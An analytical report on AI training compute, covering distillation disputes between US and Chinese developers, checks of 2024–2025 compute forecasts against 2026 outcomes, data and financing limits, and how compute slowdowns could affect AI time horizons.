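In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

AsiaOne also reports that American and Chinese officials had discussed the dispute privately in July, at talks in Chengdu. The American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

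Distillation has legitimate uses. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models in areas such as maths and coding, then distilling them into one model. The American complaint is about whose model is being distilled.

More than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents reviewed by Reuters show that training on the output of other developers' models is common. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller models. The documents don't show how much this practice contributed to V4 or K3.

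AsiaOne reports opposing views on why the gap has narrowed, both from sources with an interest in the answer. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8, a billion tokens of worked solutions would cost $25,000. Any of these companies could easily afford that, and a billion tokens is a lot of material for the later stages of training. Replacing V4-Pro's 33 trillion pretraining tokens at the same price would cost $825 million. These rough figures suggest that distillation could have saved a developer much of the expensive work of producing good reasoning and agent data, but the developer would still have had to pay for pretraining.

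### Why following takes less compute

A developer that follows another can save compute even without copying its outputs, because it already knows what is possible. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek still had to work out a method, but it knew that reinforcement learning on long reasoning would work. OpenAI had to find that out through experiments, which use most of its research compute.

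The Chinese models don't show that the frontier could have advanced on the same compute. V4-Pro's 9.7e24 FLOP covers a single training run, made after other companies had already tried many of the approaches that don't work. If American developers had been limited to the same amount of compute, Chinese developers would have had fewer discoveries to follow and weaker models to distil.

The results of Moonshot's K3 suggest that a developer with little compute can still lead in areas it concentrates on. K3 topped a public leaderboard for web development on its launch day, the first time an open model had beaten every closed one in that blind comparison. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Moonshot reported that K3 scored 42%, two points above the best closed model. Moonshot conceded in its launch post, however, that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

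Epoch found that the gap between American and Chinese developers widened only slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026, even though American companies bought more chips. One reason may be that the compute used in the largest known American training run only doubled between February 2025 and September 2026, while DeepSeek's pretraining compute tripled from V3 to V4-Pro. The controls have also had less effect than they might have, because Chinese developers could rent chips abroad while they trained all of these models. Models trained after the new licence deadline in February 2027 will be a better test of the controls.

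## Forecasts of the limits, checked against events

Since 2024, researchers have published detailed forecasts of how far AI compute could grow, and enough time has passed to check some of their numbers. Most of them underestimated how many chips the industry would buy and how much power it would obtain. But the size of the largest known training run has grown more slowly than recent forecasts implied.

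### Four ceilings for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. If it did, the largest training run would reach 2e29 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1. Epoch estimated the supply of each input in 2030, guessed how much of it one developer could get, and converted that amount into FLOP.

| Limit | Available to one developer in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
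|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Delays between chips | – | 3e30–1e32 |

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1, whose chips needed 27 MW of capacity, including cooling. Epoch expected savings of 4x from better chips, 2x from 8-bit arithmetic and 3x from longer runs, or 24x in total:

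27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

Epoch projected that American data centres would have 30 GW of power for AI by 2030. It assumed that the best-supplied company would have a third of that and could put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one run. That would be just enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP, which Epoch judged feasible.

The supply estimate already looks too low. Epoch started from 3 GW at the end of 2023 and assumed growth of about 47% a year, which gives 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The AI chips sold worldwide by then needed about 30 GW, roughly half of it in the United States. Epoch also expected power to run short first and chips second, but memory chips were the tightest limit in 2026. Its ranking was for 2030, though, and the state moratoria could still make power the tightest limit by then.

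If training compute grew 4x a year from Llama 3.1, it would reach about 8e26 FLOP by September 2026, close to Epoch's estimate of 9.4e26 for GPT-6 Astra. From that estimate, compute would have to grow about 3.5x a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

### Forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, in September 2025. Epoch extended each trend unless there was a specific reason for it to stop. It concluded that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, or shortages of chips or energy.

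If training runs had grown 4–5x a year from Grok 4, the record holder at the time, the largest would have reached 2.5–3.3e27 FLOP by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra used about a third of that. Astra matches the 2024 forecast but misses the 2025 one because xAI's Grok models had jumped far ahead of the earlier trend. Some larger runs may be missing from the public record. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, assuming that Anthropic used 300 MW of chips for three months. That would still be only about half the size projected by the trend.

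Longer training runs may soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4x a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months, the longest worthwhile length, around 2027. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from 5x a year to 3.6x.

#### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI research becomes largely automated within three years. Its hardware numbers come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected chips to become 1.35x as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65x a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Together, these would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25x a year, from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027.

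Dean's forecast for 2025 was good. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million, and Epoch's later figure is about 20 million. For the end of 2026, the earlier calculation from chip sales gives 53 million, a third more than Dean expected. Dean also forecast that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have gone from Dean's figure of 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.6 million a year later, compared with Epoch's estimate of 1.74 million.

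Power was Dean's largest error. Dean forecast 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026, counting everything in the data centre, but OpenAI's Abilene site needs about 1,200. Dean's forecast of $600 billion in spending on AI data centres in 2026 was closer. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), the credit rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to invest a combined $800 billion, some of it on things other than AI.

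#### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from 2025, is more pessimistic. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they would lose too much if it failed. They prefer to fund a step, see what it earns and then decide on the next. But each step takes longer than the last:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
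|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million–$1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected one around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year.

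No such slowdown had appeared by 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending was growing even faster. But the argument has not been fully tested, because the longest delays come with new chip factories. Epoch also expected that developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. In the public record, total compute instead grew quickly while the compute used in the largest training run grew slowly.

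#### The scores

The table also includes a forecast from Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that by the end of 2026 Colossus 2 would more than double the record for the number of GPT-4-scale models a site could train in a month. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November, enough for about 60 such runs a month.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction for 2026 | Outcome |
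|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: largest training run | August 2024 | 8e26 FLOP by September, on trend | 9.4e26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI: US power for AI | August 2024 | 9.5 GW | About 15 GW a year earlier |
| Dean: world AI compute | April 2025 | 40 million H100-equivalents | About 53 million, if sales grow 2.5x |
| Dean: world power for AI | April 2025 | 29 GW | About 70 GW, on the same assumption |
| Dean: AI data centre spending | April 2025 | $600 billion | $800 billion by six companies, not all for AI |
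| Epoch AI: largest training run | September 2025 | 2.5–3.3e27 FLOP by September, on trend | 9.4e26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI: growth in world AI compute | September 2025 | 2.3x | About 2.7x |
| Epoch AI: growth in OpenAI's compute spending | 2025 | Below 2.2x | About 3x planned |
| Lee: GPT-4-size runs a month at Colossus 2 | December 2025 | More than 40 | About 60 |

Epoch AI also projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Outsiders can't properly check that projection because so many leading models have no compute estimate.

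Developers evidently could have trained larger models than the known ones. By the earlier estimate, training GPT-6 Astra would have occupied well under 1% of the chips sold by then, so physical limits don't explain why the largest known training runs grew so slowly. Developers had reasons to use the rest of the chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users.

### The data shortage

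The data ceiling depends on the kind of model as well as the amount of text. If a developer has *D* tokens and the best ratio is *r* tokens per active parameter, the model should have *D* ÷ *r* active parameters. The factor-of-six rule then gives the largest compute-optimal run without repeating any data:

largest run = 6 × *D*² ÷ *r*

At the 2022 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens (the low end of Epoch's range) is enough data for a training run of about 5e28 FLOP. Nesov's ratio of 240, for 30x sparsity, lowers that ceiling twelvefold to 4e27 FLOP, although training is then more effective per FLOP.

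With Nesov's 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, models start to run short in 2027. A developer can then repeat the data or train a larger model on less of it than would be ideal, and Nesov splits the shortfall equally between the two. If the ideal amount of data is *s* times what exists:

passes over the data = √*s*

active parameters = √*s* × the ideal number

The total compute stays the same, because the model is √*s* times larger and trains on √*s* times fewer tokens than the ideal. The last column of the table gives the largest model that the year's hardware could serve at 80 tokens per second, calculated as in the section on memory.

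| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Ideal tokens | Passes over the data | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (8x sparsity) | 6e27 | 350 trillion | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 (30x) | 2e28 | 900 trillion | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2031 (30x) | 2.2e29 | 3,000 trillion | 3.9 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

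Nesov concludes that training compute becomes the limit on model size from 2028, because the models then fit comfortably in memory even at 30x sparsity. This depends on Nvidia's Kyber racks, which may be late. On the racks due before Kyber, models can have at most 83 trillion parameters. A developer without Kyber could go back to 8x sparsity, for which the same calculation gives a 2028 model of about 75 trillion parameters, just under that limit.

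The weakest part of Nesov's forecast is the figure of 200 trillion tokens. No leading company publishes the size of its training data. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, and a company with years of video or millions of coding customers may have far more data than Nesov assumes. Epoch AI thinks human-written text could run short but expects images, video and AI-generated data to make up for the shortage. Reinforcement learning also needs less human data.

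Nesov forecasts that growth in pretraining compute will slow after 2028 even if data is plentiful. He expects compute to grow 15x from 2026 to 2028, or 3.9x a year, and then 11x from 2028 to 2031, or 2.2x a year. He expects an AI company to devote about 3 GW to pretraining its 2028 model and 11 GW to its 2031 model, both of which would need funding.

### Paying for it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, 3 GW would cost $150 billion.

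The largest cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that their capital spending was about to exceed the cash from their operations. Moody's expects them to spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, compared with cash flow after dividends of $644 billion in the year to June. 金融界 also reports that, by the middle of 2026, the five largest had about $770 billion of debt and $2.8 trillion of spending commitments, most of which Moody's does not count as debt. By late October, Bloomberg's count of the commitments had passed $3 trillion.

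The AI developers' own results for the third quarter were mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million and disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

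Investors became more cautious that autumn. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that global issuance of AI debt had already fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few very large deals can dominate a month's total, so two months aren't enough to establish a trend. But the Bank of England warned in late November that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

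#### The case that money will keep coming

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from a single example that money is unlikely to be the next limit. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan while its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch could trace nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

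Most of the money pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can claim the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75% interest, and the unprotected part carries 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google provides a similar guarantee on the rent.

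The unprotected $4.5 billion is the best evidence for Epoch's view, because those lenders took on Anthropic's risk directly. The rest of the debt shows that lenders trust Broadcom and Google. Both companies profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, so a fall in demand would cut their sales just as they had to honour the guarantees. Epoch also published before the autumn, when borrowing was easier.

Revenue is the stronger argument. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and so for better models, but they don't assume it will last. Coding agents may have caused one last growth spurt, and if the two companies' revenue kept tripling each year,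 it would equal the whole world economy in about six years. The companies count sales through cloud partners differently, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.

Demand for chips had not weakened by November. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, describes analysts cutting their spending forecasts while companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years. Both can be true if buyers want the capacity but lenders are less willing to fund it.

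The growth of compute could slow even if spending keeps rising. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030, or 19% a year. Apollo is an investment firm that led the lending for Anthropic's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so annual purchases of computing power would grow about 1.8x a year (1.19 × 1.49) instead of 2.5x.

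### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how compute slowdowns would affect the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

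In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so the model implies that one is proportional to the other:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

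Growth here means the rate of doubling. If a company's research and training compute took twice as long to double, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

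Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less text than was optimal. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Allowing for that increased the forecast delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven, so the main forecast may understate the delay.

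#### Could better algorithms compensate?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, forecasts that limits on compute will slow progress only somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly making up for them.

If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, their combined growth is 15x a year. If compute growth fell to 2.2x, as Nesov forecasts for 2028 to 2031, algorithms would have to improve 6.8x a year to make up the difference. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, overall progress would continue at about 70% of its old rate, measured on a log scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress would slow too, because companies would run fewer experiments, and overall progress would fall to about half its old rate.

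The answer therefore depends on whether researchers are short of compute or of ideas. In a version where Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the number of researchers matters and keeps growing, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

Events since 2024 show that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs. The best score on Epoch's combined index of AI tests has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, even though the largest known run has only doubled in size since February 2025. These results don't test the forecasting model, because it counts compute used for experiments as well as training, and OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025.

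The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do the research themselves and improve quickly without more chips. METR thought substantial automation was likely once AI could handle tasks that take tens of hours. But automated researchers would also need compute for their experiments. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading company uses 5–10% of its compute to run automated researchers and 35% for the experiments they design.
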